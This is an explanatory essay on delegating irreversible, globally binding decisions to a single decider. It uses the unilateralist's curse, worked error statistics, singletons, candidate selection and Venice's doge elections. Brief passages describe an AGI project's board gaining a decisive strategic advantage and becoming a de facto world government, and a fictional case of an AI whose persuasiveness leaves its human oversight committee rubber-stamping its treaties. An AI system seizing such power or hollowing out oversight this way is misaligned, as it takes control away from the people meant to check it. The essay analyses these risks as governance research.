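# Delegating humanity's irreversible decisions to a single trusted decider

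## What it means to hand an irreversible decision to one decider

Some decisions bind everyone and cannot be reversed. One is whether to release a self-spreading organism, and another may become how to divide space among those able to settle it. When several governments or companies could each make such a decision alone, they might agree beforehand to leave it to a single person, institution or AI system, and to obey the ruling even if they think it is wrong. The idea draws on older work about group error and delegation, and it has gained attention because of advanced AI.

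*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a case in which any of twenty technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols into the air. Each nation studies the question separately and wants what is best for everyone. Nineteen conclude that the costs outweigh the benefits, but the twentieth concludes the opposite and starts spraying. The average global temperature falls by almost a degree.

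Nobody in this story is selfish or especially foolish. But if one nation sprays, it changes the sky for everyone, and the other nineteen can't prevent that by refusing. The outcome therefore depends on the highest of twenty estimates, which is probably too high. Suppose spraying would do harm, and each nation has only a one in twenty chance of mistaking it for a benefit. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one nation goes ahead is about 64 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

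One of the remedies they discuss, and the one at issue here, changes who may act without changing anyone's opinion. The nations assign the decision to the group as a whole or to one member, and the others stand aside whatever they believe.

The aerosol story also leaves out that real powers would be rivals. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated that when two groups race to settle the universe in full view of each other, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. A government that took this seriously would have reason to start gathering resources early, even if it thought settlement premature. So people ask a common decider both to correct over-optimism and to remove the reason to race, but the arithmetic of the twenty estimates only shows that it could correct over-optimism.

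An *irreversible decision* is one whose main effects nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or harm. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. If a nation regretted spraying aerosols, it could stop and they would fall out of the air within a few years, but it could not restore a failed harvest. Thomas Austin, a grazier, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. He had no way to undo the release, and the rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

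The *principals* are the parties who hand over a decision and on whose behalf someone else acts. In the aerosol case, they are the twenty nations. Other countries share the same atmosphere, but they are not principals unless someone makes them so. The *decider* is the one person, institution or AI system whose ruling is final for all parties. Its *mandate* is the written terms that set out what it may decide, which aims should guide it, and how long its authority lasts.

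A *post-AGI power* is a state, company or coalition that controls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all human cognitive work. Such a power could take far more irreversible steps on its own than any single party can today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists highly destructive technologies and mechanisms that lock in values among the "grand challenges" that rapid AI progress would bring.

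### The long reflection

The question of who should decide arises most sharply in proposals to postpone the decision. William MacAskill uses the term *long reflection* for a period in which humanity, after reducing its risk of extinction to near zero, works out what is worth aiming at before committing itself. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill suggests that this might take a million years. In another interview, reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), the figure is 10,000 years, with perhaps ten billion people debating. MacAskill compares spending that long, in a civilisation that may last for billions of years, to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

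The main argument for waiting is that people have been confident in moral views that turned out to be wrong. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill infers that people today probably hold views that will look as bad to their descendants. People can correct such errors unless an irreversible decision has made them permanent. In *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives the example that space settlers who had left a few hundred years ago might have carried slavery across the galaxy.

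Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* made the idea of a long reflection better known. According to *What is existential security?*, Ord places this period between reaching safety and achieving humanity's potential. Some critics took it for a ban on all new technology. Ord rejected that reading in a reply to Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, and said the delay would cover only radical steps, such as building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or spreading humanity through the galaxy. Ord would ideally give the reflection thousands of years and puts the upper limit at millions, after which waiting starts to use up an appreciable share of the future. Ord is also wary of formalizing the process, because a formal process could get stuck.

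Wei Dai doubts that lack of time is the main problem. In Dai's view, people are bad at philosophy and bad at noticing that they are, so they might stop reflecting early out of shared overconfidence. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that long chains of moral reasoning accumulate mistakes unless someone checks them against experience, so people should reflect while they expand rather than beforehand. Bentham's Bulldog, drawing on MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that the wait could be shorter because AI might get through more reflection in a few years than people could in a thousand.

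I find none of these as awkward for the proposal as a point that Lukas Gloor makes in a passage that MichaelA quotes.

Gloor observes that a future controlled by careful, modest people is already the safe case, and that most of the danger lies in futures where such people lose control. A plan to wait therefore works only as well as it restrains those who do not want to wait. If twenty powers agree to hold off, they face the aerosol case again every year until the wait ends, since any of them may conclude that it has reflected enough. Ord's informal version also leaves open who would decide whether a technology counts as radical or whether its risk has fallen far enough. A single decider could settle both questions. MacAskill thought it very unlikely that events would follow the plan.

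### Advice, veto and decision

People who delegate a decision can grant more or less power. An adviser supplies arguments and leaves others to act. MacAskill wanted AI systems in roughly this role, doing moral philosophy and perhaps devising new experiences that bear on moral questions, while people still made the judgements. He thought it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell even a well-controlled AI to work out what is right and then do it, though in the interview he left room for a gradual transfer over a very long time.

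Advice does not remove the unilateralist's curse. If twenty nations read the same report, the most optimistic one can still start spraying. Shared evidence may bring their estimates closer together, but Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree about a project's value after a thorough briefing.

A veto lets its holder stop a project but not start one, and its effect depends on how many parties hold one. If a single body holds the only veto over twenty eager nations, it is close to being the decider, because almost any project will find a sponsor among them and will then go ahead unless the body blocks it. If all twenty nations hold vetoes, the curse works in reverse, and the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling. Their main example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block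 a resolution on anything but procedure, although national interest explains some of those vetoes better than honest error does.

Too many vetoes are safer than too many launches only when waiting is harmless and the sponsors of a blocked project can try again next year. If the project is a defence against an approaching disaster, a refusal can be as final as a launch.

Deciding, in the full sense, means binding the parties not to go ahead if the answer is no and not to obstruct if it is yes.

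An adviser can become the decider without being given formal authority. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) counts a decision as handed over when a human is still formally in the loop but in practice does whatever the AI recommends. In a fictional scenario set in 2028, an AI system negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the human oversight committee approves the treaty without objection because every earlier objection ended with the committee persuaded that it had been wrong. A commenter on the piece suggests that a president who makes every decision personally, but only from briefings that an AI wrote, may already have handed over a good deal. A practical test is whether the principals ever act against advice they dislike. If they never do, the adviser is the decider, even if its mandate describes a different role.

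### Persons, institutions and AI systems

A person is the simplest decider to picture and can make a decision within hours. But people die, so a person given authority over matters that take centuries needs successors. Rules for choosing those successors make the role an institution.

A single decider can be an institution whose members disagree. The twenty nations could bind themselves to a majority vote, which would count as a single decider because it would yield one ruling that all obey, however many people took part. Groups can also improvise such a procedure. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines for resuming the research.

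*Handoff* means giving AI systems the final say over high-stakes decisions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) favours handoff because AI could come to surpass people in virtue, intellect and speed, and compares it to representative democracy, in which voters already delegate their decisions. The comparison is fair about delegation but weaker about what happens after a decision is made. Voters can replace a representative and often reverse the policy, but replacing the decider cannot undo an irreversible decision.

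Giving a decision to an AI system also raises the question of how much power the system holds, apart from how well it rules. Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust, where handing over trust means putting AIs in a position to seriously harm their principals if they chose to. An AI that rules on aerosols with no means of enforcement has been handed little more than a decision, but if it also runs the satellites and weapons that enforce its rulings, it has been handed trust as well.

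### From a limited decider to a singleton

A decider for one class of decisions would have a much smaller role than a world government, but some mandates would bring it close to one. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

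Bostrom's definition of a singleton is deliberately wide. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. It doesn't have to run everything, and could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races and a destructive rush for space. The main risk is that if a singleton turns bad, a whole civilisation turns bad with it. A badly run state today may lose its people to emigration or fall behind its competitors, but a bad singleton would face neither pressure.

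A body that rules only on aerosols has neither of Bostrom's two powers. Its principals keep their armies and their taxes, and they can stop obeying. A body that divides up space is a harder case, because allocating territory is one of Bostrom's own examples of a singleton's power. Although its mandate is narrow, this body may need extensive force to make the division final. If a single launch by a defiant party could defeat the division, the body must be able to stop every such launch for as long as anyone can attempt one.

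A decider can also gain power beyond its original task without anyone intending it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this might happen to the first project to build AGI. Someone has to choose the principles the AI will follow, and the obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say, including when the principles are unclear or someone proposes to change them. If AI then improves fast enough, the board's AI could give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. The project might then be able to disarm other militaries without bloodshed, or seize the resources of space and keep others out. The board would have become a de facto world government, although it set out to supervise an engineering project.

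Much of this depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the progress is, all of which is uncertain according to the note. Other countries might also force their way in while they still could, by threatening war or withholding parts for making computer chips. A private company is the least likely to get that far, since its own government could watch it and take it over.

On this account, the early warning sign is that the decider has the last word on its own mandate. It can then widen its subject matter or extend its term, and if it can also enforce its rulings, the principals have little power to refuse. Bostrom adds that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might last indefinitely. Forethought would prefer an explicitly interim governing arrangement that must be renegotiated after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat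 agreed to do. Such a clause works only if the principals can still make the decider stop when the date arrives. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) argues that if the decider is an AI, people should keep their own decision-making institutions running throughout, because the AIs may one day hand the decisions back.

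## How one decider removes the scatter of estimates, and what error remains

The statistical model behind the aerosol story shows how much a single decider helps and what the limits are. Bostrom and colleagues imagine N agents who each consider the same project. Its true value to everyone is V*, which none of them knows. Each agent estimates this value as V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, so no agent is biased.

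Suppose the project is harmful, so that V* is negative. An agent still judges it correctly unless its error exceeds −V*, which is what it takes to lift the estimate above zero. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no greater than x. One agent then gets the answer right with probability F(−V*), and all N get it right with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is therefore

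1 − F(−V*)^N

This rises towards certainty as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit too small to make the project look good to anyone.

For example, suppose there are five nations, V* = −1, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is roughly 0.84, so each nation has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. The chance that at least one of the five sprays is 58 per cent. With twenty nations it would be 97 per cent.

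Economists see the same pattern in auctions, where the winning bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value. Bostrom and colleagues also compare it with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. As a group grows, the average of its estimates tends to approach the truth, while the highest estimate, which determines the outcome if any member can act alone, moves further above it.

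### Picking a decider by height

Bostrom and colleagues call the remedy of standing aside *moral deference*, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". In the simplest version, the *tallest-decides rule*, the tallest person able to carry out the project does so if she thinks it worthwhile, and everyone else abstains.

If the five nations adopt some equivalent of this rule, the chance of harmful spraying falls from 58 to 16 per cent. When any nation may act alone, the most optimistic one decides the outcome. Height is unrelated to optimism, so the tallest member's estimate is no more likely to be too optimistic than any other member's. Choosing the decider by lottery would work just as well. With either method, the chance of harmful spraying is the same whether five nations or fifty could have acted.

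For Bostrom and colleagues, a rule "lifts the curse" if it removes the group's tilt towards action, but such a rule can still leave a good deal of error. They find two faults in letting the tallest member decide. It gives no protection if that member is biased or mistaken, and people are very unlikely to accept it. The example shows the first fault, since 16 per cent is the error rate of one nation judging alone, and such errors accumulate over a series of decisions. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier working version of the argument, adds that the rule covers only launching a project. If any member can also sabotage a project, the group needs a matching rule against sabotage.

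Now suppose that spraying would do good, with V* = +1. If any of the five nations may act, the benefit is lost only when all five badly underestimate it, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. A single decider wrongly refuses 16 per cent of the time. Handing over the decision therefore makes harmful projects less likely to go ahead but good ones more likely to be refused. If good and bad projects are equally common and matter equally, this is worth doing, because the overall error rate falls from 29 to 16 per cent. But if nearly three in four projects are good, the five nations make no more mistakes acting freely than they would under one decider.

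The historical objection to conformity applies here. Much of what we now call progress began with someone whose contemporaries disapproved, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones. They also suggest that unilateral action may have offset excessive deference to authority in past centuries, in which case removing unilateral action would help only if that deference has also gone. They don't settle whether it has. If all five nations underestimated every project by one unit, a single decider would refuse our good project half the time, while five nations free to act alone would all refuse it only 3 per cent of the time.

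### One authority can use several estimates

The 16 per cent risk is avoidable, because the nations can give one body the final decision and still use all five opinions. If they vote and obey the majority, harmful spraying requires at least three of the five to make the same mistake, which has a 3 per cent chance of happening. If they instead report their numerical estimates to a decider who acts on the average, independent errors partly cancel. The standard deviation of the average is 1 divided by the square root of 5, or about 0.45, so the chance of harmful spraying drops to 1.3 per cent.

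| Who settles the matter | Harmful project goes ahead (V* = −1) | Good project is refused (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One arbitrarily picked decider | 16% | 16% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| One decider using the average of all five estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Most of the argument for a single decider concerns the change from the first row to the second. The next drop, from 16 per cent to about 1 per cent, comes from pooling estimates, so a decider who ignores the other four nations' estimates does not get it.

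The average beats the vote because a vote discards how strongly each nation leans. But as Bostrom and colleagues point out, a majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, so one outlier can't distort the result much. A nation that reported +10 when it believed −1 would raise the average of five estimates by more than two units, enough to turn a clear refusal into a clear approval. In the model nobody would do this, because everyone wants the same thing. Rival governments might, so a decider who serves them would have reason to prefer the median.

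Pooling estimates can also be impossible. If the question is whether to publish a dangerous discovery, the people who could estimate the danger may have to learn the discovery first. For groups that cannot confer, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each member act only if it believes a majority of those able to act would approve. How well this works depends on how well the members can guess one another's views.

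### Holding back without a decider

Nations that understand the curse could also correct for it themselves. A sensible bidder at an auction bids below her own valuation, because she will win mainly when she has overestimated. In the same way, a nation can reason that its choice to spray matters only if all the others have declined, and that their declining is evidence against spraying. Assuming that project values are normally distributed around zero, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four.

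With four nations and a bar of 1, the harmful project goes ahead about 9 per cent of the time and the good one is refused about 6 per cent of the time. Both rates are lower than the lone decider's 16 per cent. So in theory, independent agents who keep to the bar can make fewer errors than a single authority that consults nobody.

They need graded estimates to do it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers the case where each agent receives only a favourable or an unfavourable impression. It is not rational for everyone to act on a favourable impression, for the reason just given. But if everyone therefore stays silent regardless, silence carries no information, and each again has reason to act. Each agent with a favourable impression should instead act only with some probability. Suppose there are fifteen agents whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, and both mistakes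 are equally bad. Each should act on a favourable impression about 15 per cent of the time, and the group then launches a harmful project in 43 per cent of cases. That is far below the 99 per cent for a group that acts naively, but still worse than one decider, who errs 25 per cent of the time, or a majority vote, which errs less than 2 per cent of the time.

In practice, people are somewhere between naive and rational. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants who could each impose an outcome on everyone tended to do so even when it looked only slightly better than the alternative and others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from imposing an outcome that looked good. The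 first tendency was usually stronger, so they imposed outcomes too often. Their dislike of sole responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

A handful of governments weighing an irreversible step are in roughly that position, so 58 per cent is probably too high for five of them. The same finding is also a problem for a single decider, who is always solely responsible. If fear of blame lowered the decider's estimates by half a unit, wrongful refusals would rise from 16 to 31 per cent.

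### Accuracy, bias and shared mistakes

A decider that judges better than the nations might not need to consult them. To match a five-nation majority's 3 per cent chance of a wrong decision, the errors in its estimates must have a standard deviation of about 0.54, compared with 1 for each nation. The average of three or four nations' independent estimates would be about that accurate. To match the average of all five, the decider's standard deviation must fall to 0.45.

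Everyone's errors may be larger than the example assumes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often contain the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should send it on even if the first screening flags possible side effects, because many later stages of development exist only to find them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Data on tail risks are scarce, so people rely on theoretical models that give widely different answers. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 2, five agents who are each free to act launch our harmful project 84 per cent of the time, and a single decider launches it 31 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five launches it 17 per cent of the time, which is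 no better than the single decider in the original example.

Unlike scatter, bias doesn't cancel out over repeated decisions. A nation that decides alone and overestimates every project by 0.5 launches the harmful one 31 per cent of the time instead of 16. If it were one of five nations and the others were unbiased, a majority vote would go wrong just under 5 per cent of the time, and a decision based on their average estimate about 2 per cent. Pooling dilutes one member's bias but does little about a bias that all members share. If all five overestimate by 0.5, a decision based on the average would be wrong 13 per cent of the time.

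There is some reason to expect such a bias. Bostrom and colleagues note that nations that thought a project foolish may never have built the means to carry it out. Those still able to act would then be disproportionately the ones that favor it, and a decider picked from among them would be more likely to favor it too.

Nations can also make the same mistake because they use the same climate model or read the same flawed study. Suppose half of the variance in each nation's error comes from a source common to all five. The chance of harmful spraying is then 41 per cent if anyone may act, 16 per cent with one decider, 11 per cent by majority and 10 per cent on the average. These chances are closer together than they would be if the errors were independent, because the nations' estimates differ less, which makes the most optimistic one less extreme, and pooling has less independent error to cancel.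 Adding nations would not help much, since even an unlimited number of estimates with this common source would leave an 8 per cent chance of harmful spraying. If the nations shared all of their error, every rule in the table would give 16 per cent.

This matters for panels of AI systems. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents built on the same base model can make correlated errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of five fraud-detecting agents that all miss a new scheme because the model they share misreads the same pattern of language. Agents may also drift towards whichever view appears to be winning, including in votes where they can see one another's choices. A decider can prevent some of this drift by collecting each agent's estimate before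 it sees the others, but this does not remove errors that come from a shared base model.

### When one expert should outweigh a group

So far the five nations have been equally good judges. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how people with the same goal but different abilities should combine their judgements. Berend and Sapir (2001), in *Optimality of the Expert Rule Under Partial Information*, set out the answer for yes-or-no questions. Someone who is right with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p) of being right. The group should weight each opinion by the logarithm of those odds and follow the heavier side. It should obey one expert against everyone else only if

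log[p/(1 − p)] > the sum of the others' log-odds.

Adding the logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying the odds. Four people who are each right 60 per cent of the time have odds of 1.5 each, and multiplying those four odds together gives about 5.06. To overrule all four, the expert needs odds better than 5.06 to 1, which means being right more than 83.5 per cent of the time. Overruling better judges requires much greater accuracy. Each nation in the main example is right 84 per cent of the time, so an expert would have to be right 99.9 per cent of the time to overrule four of them.

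An expert who falls short of the condition may still be a better decider than an equal vote. If someone who is right 80 per cent of the time joins the four who are each right 60 per cent of the time, a simple majority of the five is right 75 per cent of the time, so the group would do better to always follow the expert. The best rule is to follow the expert unless all four others disagree with the expert, which is right 80.5 per cent of the time, half a percentage point more than always following the expert.

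Berend and Sapir stress that their condition concerns the worst case, where the expert stands alone, and that an expert who fails it can still perform well overall. They also study how often the best member of a group would meet the condition. If abilities are spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent, the best of five people meets it about one time in five, and the best of ten less than one time in 200.

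The rule assumes that members judge independently and that the group knows how reliable each one is. Reliability is hard to establish for decisions that nobody has made before, and a forecaster's record on ordinary questions may not carry over to dividing space. The rule in this form also treats both mistakes as equally bad. If a wrongful launch were ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal, an expert who wanted to launch against the four would need ten times the odds of being right, which means being right 98 per cent of the time.

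### How many approvals to require

How many people should have to say yes also depends on whether one kind of error does more harm than the other. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two organisations, each with two people who screen projects. In a polyarchy, either person can approve a project alone, while in a hierarchy both must approve it. If each person independently approves a given project with probability p, it passes the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p².

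With the error rates from the aerosol example, the polyarchy approves 29 per cent of harmful projects and rejects 2.5 per cent of good ones, while the hierarchy approves 2.5 per cent of harmful projects and rejects 29 per cent of good ones. The two organisations reach different decisions only when the screeners disagree, so the choice between them depends on whether a project with one yes and one no is worth approving. With these error rates, if good and harmful projects are equally common and have equal stakes, such a project has an expected value of zero and the two organisations do equally well. If harmful projects instead do more damage than good ones bring benefit, requiring both approvals is better.

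That comparison holds the screeners' standards fixed. When Sah and Stiglitz let the standards adjust, screeners in the polyarchy become stricter, because each knows that nobody will recheck an approval and that other screeners have already rejected some of the projects. In a case they solve in full, where gains and losses are equal, the polyarchy then does better when fewer than half of all projects are good, which reverses the result for fixed standards. This counts against assuming that independent powers will keep acting naively. But the firms in this model bear the losses from the projects they approve, while a nation that sprays aerosols passes much of the loss to its neighbours.

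Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the analysis to a committee of any size and ask how many approvals it should require. A simple majority is best when members are as likely to pass a bad project as to reject a good one and the average project has zero value. The committee should require more approvals if the average project has negative value and members are more likely to pass a bad project than to reject a good one.

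Under their method, the number of approvals the five nations should require depends on how much worse a wrongful launch is than a wrongful refusal. Suppose projects are worth either +1 or −1 in the nations' estimates, with each equally likely. Three approvals are then enough if a wrongful launch is no more than about five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Beyond that the nations should require four, and beyond about 150 times they should require all five.

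At ten to one, the rule requires four of the five nations to agree, so any two can block a launch. The committee would launch a harmful project 0.3 per cent of the time and refuse a good one 18 per cent of the time. A lone decider who weighed the two errors in the same way would launch only on an estimate above 1.15. That decider would do worse than the committee on both counts, wrongly launching 1.6 per cent of the time and wrongly refusing 56 per cent of the time.

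## Choosing the decider, and by what right it decides

The comparisons so far assumed the decider's accuracy was known. In practice the principals have to estimate it, and they can misjudge a candidate just as they can misjudge a project.

Suppose ten candidates stand for the post. How well each would decide, their true quality, has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The principals give each candidate a score equal to true quality plus an independent error, which also has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages about 2.2. But half the variance in the scores comes from error, so the winner's true quality averages half that, about 1.1.

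Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Each score is unbiased on its own, but candidates whose scores are too high by chance are more likely to come top. In 2007 Smith and Winkler corrected a fault in their simulation, which raised the expected shortfall from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart.

Picking the top scorer is still the right choice. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, points out in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision a bad one. A winner with a true quality of 1.1 is much better than someone picked at random, who averages zero. The harm comes when the principals use the winner's score to decide whether to delegate at all. Suppose a majority vote would do as well as a decider of quality 1.5. A winner who scores 2.2 seems much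 better than the vote, but has less than a one in three chance of really being better.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each score towards the average, and to pull less reliable scores harder. In the example, this halves every score. The correction can also change the ranking. If a well-known judge scores 1.5 with an error of only 0.5, the corrected score is 1.2. A newcomer who scores 2.5 with an error of 2 drops to 0.5. So an impressive candidate with a short record may be a worse choice than a familiar one who impressed the principals less. More accurate assessment can also help as much as a much wider search. Halving the error for all ten candidates raises the winner's true quality to about 1.4, the same improvement the principals would get from assessing 24 candidates instead of ten.

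A single score leaves out some of what matters, including a candidate's attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners who agree on how much better one restaurant is than another and on the chance of getting a table at the better one. One takes the chance and the other books the safe place. Two candidates could likewise agree on every fact and value that bears on spraying aerosols and still rule differently, because one is less willing to risk a disaster. The principals would need to find out each candidate's attitude, and they might not agree on which one they want.

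### Who puts themselves forward

The ten candidates were an ordinary sample, but real candidates choose to stand. An old worry is that the people who most want power are the least fit to hold it. A post with the final say attracts people who would use it for their own ends and people who are overconfident. If everyone able to serve asks whether they would do it well, those who overrate themselves are more likely to step forward, just as the most optimistic nation is the one that sprays.

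Even a moderate tendency of this kind can make the winner's true quality much lower. Suppose that wanting the post has a correlation of −0.3 with being good at it, and that the ten candidates come from the keenest tenth of the population. The winner's true quality then averages about 0.5 instead of 1.1. The winner's score averages about 1.6, so even principals who halve it will expect too much.

Research on who seeks public office doesn't show that the tendency is general. Using records covering the whole Swedish population, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues found in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017) that politicians were on average more intelligent and better leaders than the people they represented. Findings on honesty are mixed. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that Indian students who cheated on a simple laboratory task were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues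 found the reverse in Denmark, where the more honest students leaned towards public service and the dishonest ones towards better-paid private work. They concluded that higher public salaries there would attract more dishonest applicants.

Who seeks a post therefore seems to depend more on what it offers than on any fixed link between ambition and character. None of these studies covered a post as powerful as a decider over irreversible matters, and nobody knows who would seek one. But the Danish result suggests making the post unattractive to anyone who wants it for gain.

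### Election, appointment and lot

An election pools many people's assessments of the candidates, which helps for the same reason as pooling estimates of a project. If five principals score the ten candidates independently and average their scores, the winner's true quality rises from 1.1 to 1.4. The improvement is smaller if they all rely on the same campaign speeches, and an election doesn't change which people chose to stand.

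Sometimes the strongest parties make the appointment, whatever the formal rules. According to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*, member states nominate candidates, who supply a vision statement, disclose their campaign finances and take part in webcast dialogues held by the President of the General Assembly. But the Security Council must first recommend someone, and any permanent member can veto a candidate. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that ten straw polls had failed to produce a winner by early December, with the term due to start on 1 January. The front-runner had the support of eleven of the fifteen members, but two of the four against her were permanent members. This method favours the candidate whom the strongest parties find least objectionable, who may not be the best judge. The Secretary-General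 also has far less power than a decider would.

A lottery ignores both merit and ambition. A person drawn at random from the whole population has an expected quality of zero, so in the example a lottery does worse than assessing ten eager volunteers unless the correlation between eagerness and quality is about −0.5 or lower. The evidence gives little reason to expect a correlation that negative. But the principals could draw ten candidates by lot and then assess them. As long as the people drawn agreed to serve, this would restore the winner's expected quality to 1.1, however unfit the volunteers were.

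### How Venice chose its doge

From 1268 until its fall in 1797, the Venetian Republic used a ten-round procedure of lots and votes to choose the doge, its head of state, who served for life. The electorate was the members of the Great Council aged 30 or over, about 480 men in 1268. Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, sets out the rounds as follows.

| Round | Method | Result | Approvals needed |
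|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 members of the Great Council | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 | – |
| 3 | Vote | 40 electors | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 | – |
| 5 | Vote | 25 electors | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 | – |
| 7 | Vote | 45 electors | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 | – |
| 9 | Vote | 41 electors | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

No two members of one family could sit in the same group. In the voting rounds, each elector approved or rejected every name put forward, and the group voted again if too few names reached the threshold. Drawing lots made it hard to predict who would sit in the final group of 41, and so hard to know whom to bribe, while the voting rounds let the electorate's opinions influence the choice again.

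In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) worked out what the procedure does when two factions each back one candidate and nobody changes sides. They assume that a faction with enough approvals in a group fills the next group with its own members, and that otherwise the factions share the seats in proportion to their strength. Under these assumptions, the second draw, which fills nine places, matters most. A faction of reasonable size that gets seven of the nine controls every later round. With three it has about a 20 per cent chance of winning, and with two or fewer it has lost.

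In a large electorate, their formula gives a faction with 20 per cent of the voters about a 7 per cent chance of choosing the doge. The chance rises to 19 per cent for a faction with 30 per cent of the voters, and to 33 per cent for one with 40 per cent. Under simple majority voting, none of these factions would have a chance. If the city had drawn one ballot paper at random and elected whoever it named, each faction's chance would have equalled its share of the voters. The Venetian procedure thus favours the larger side but still gives the smaller one some chance. A minority could also bargain during the election, because a group in which neither faction had enough approvals could not proceed until the two agreed. With 480 voters, such a deadlock was more likely than not once the minority had 138 supporters.

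The procedure also rewarded broad support. If a doge shared out a fixed reward among his supporters, a voter's expected share would be largest in a faction with about three quarters of the electorate, compared with just over half under majority rule. Someone trying to corrupt the election would need to win over about 77 per cent of voters for a 90 per cent chance of success, compared with just over 50 per cent under majority rule. But winning over 23 per cent would give a 10 per cent chance, while under majority rule it would give no chance.

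These results concern fairness between factions and don't show that Venice chose good doges. The lots also drew only on a closed elite. Of the 75 doges elected this way, 70 came from families that already sat on the Great Council in 1297. And people found ways around the rules. In 1423 Francesco Foscari went from 17 approvals in one ballot to 26 in the next. Allegedly, his supporters had first voted for a man nobody wanted, so that others would turn to Foscari, and then switched to Foscari themselves. He then held office for 34 years, longer than any other doge.

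Other features of the office may have mattered as much as the voting. The doge paid state expenses out of his own pocket, and strict laws limited his powers and kept him from profiting. Some of the people best placed to win may therefore not have wanted the job. Voters also preferred older men, which limited the risk of an appointment for life. Doges elected under the 1268 rules served for an average of just under seven years.

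Mowbray and Gollmann found that a seven-round version would give almost the same results, and suggest that the extra rounds served as a public ritual in which each participant showed the others that he took the choice seriously and would submit to the winner. But complexity alone does not bring acceptance. In 1528 Genoa adopted a complex mix of votes, nominations and lots to give 28 groups of nobles equal representation. Molinari simulated the rounds in *Much ado about nothing* and concluded that the system was too biased to unite the nobility.

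### What makes the decider's ruling binding

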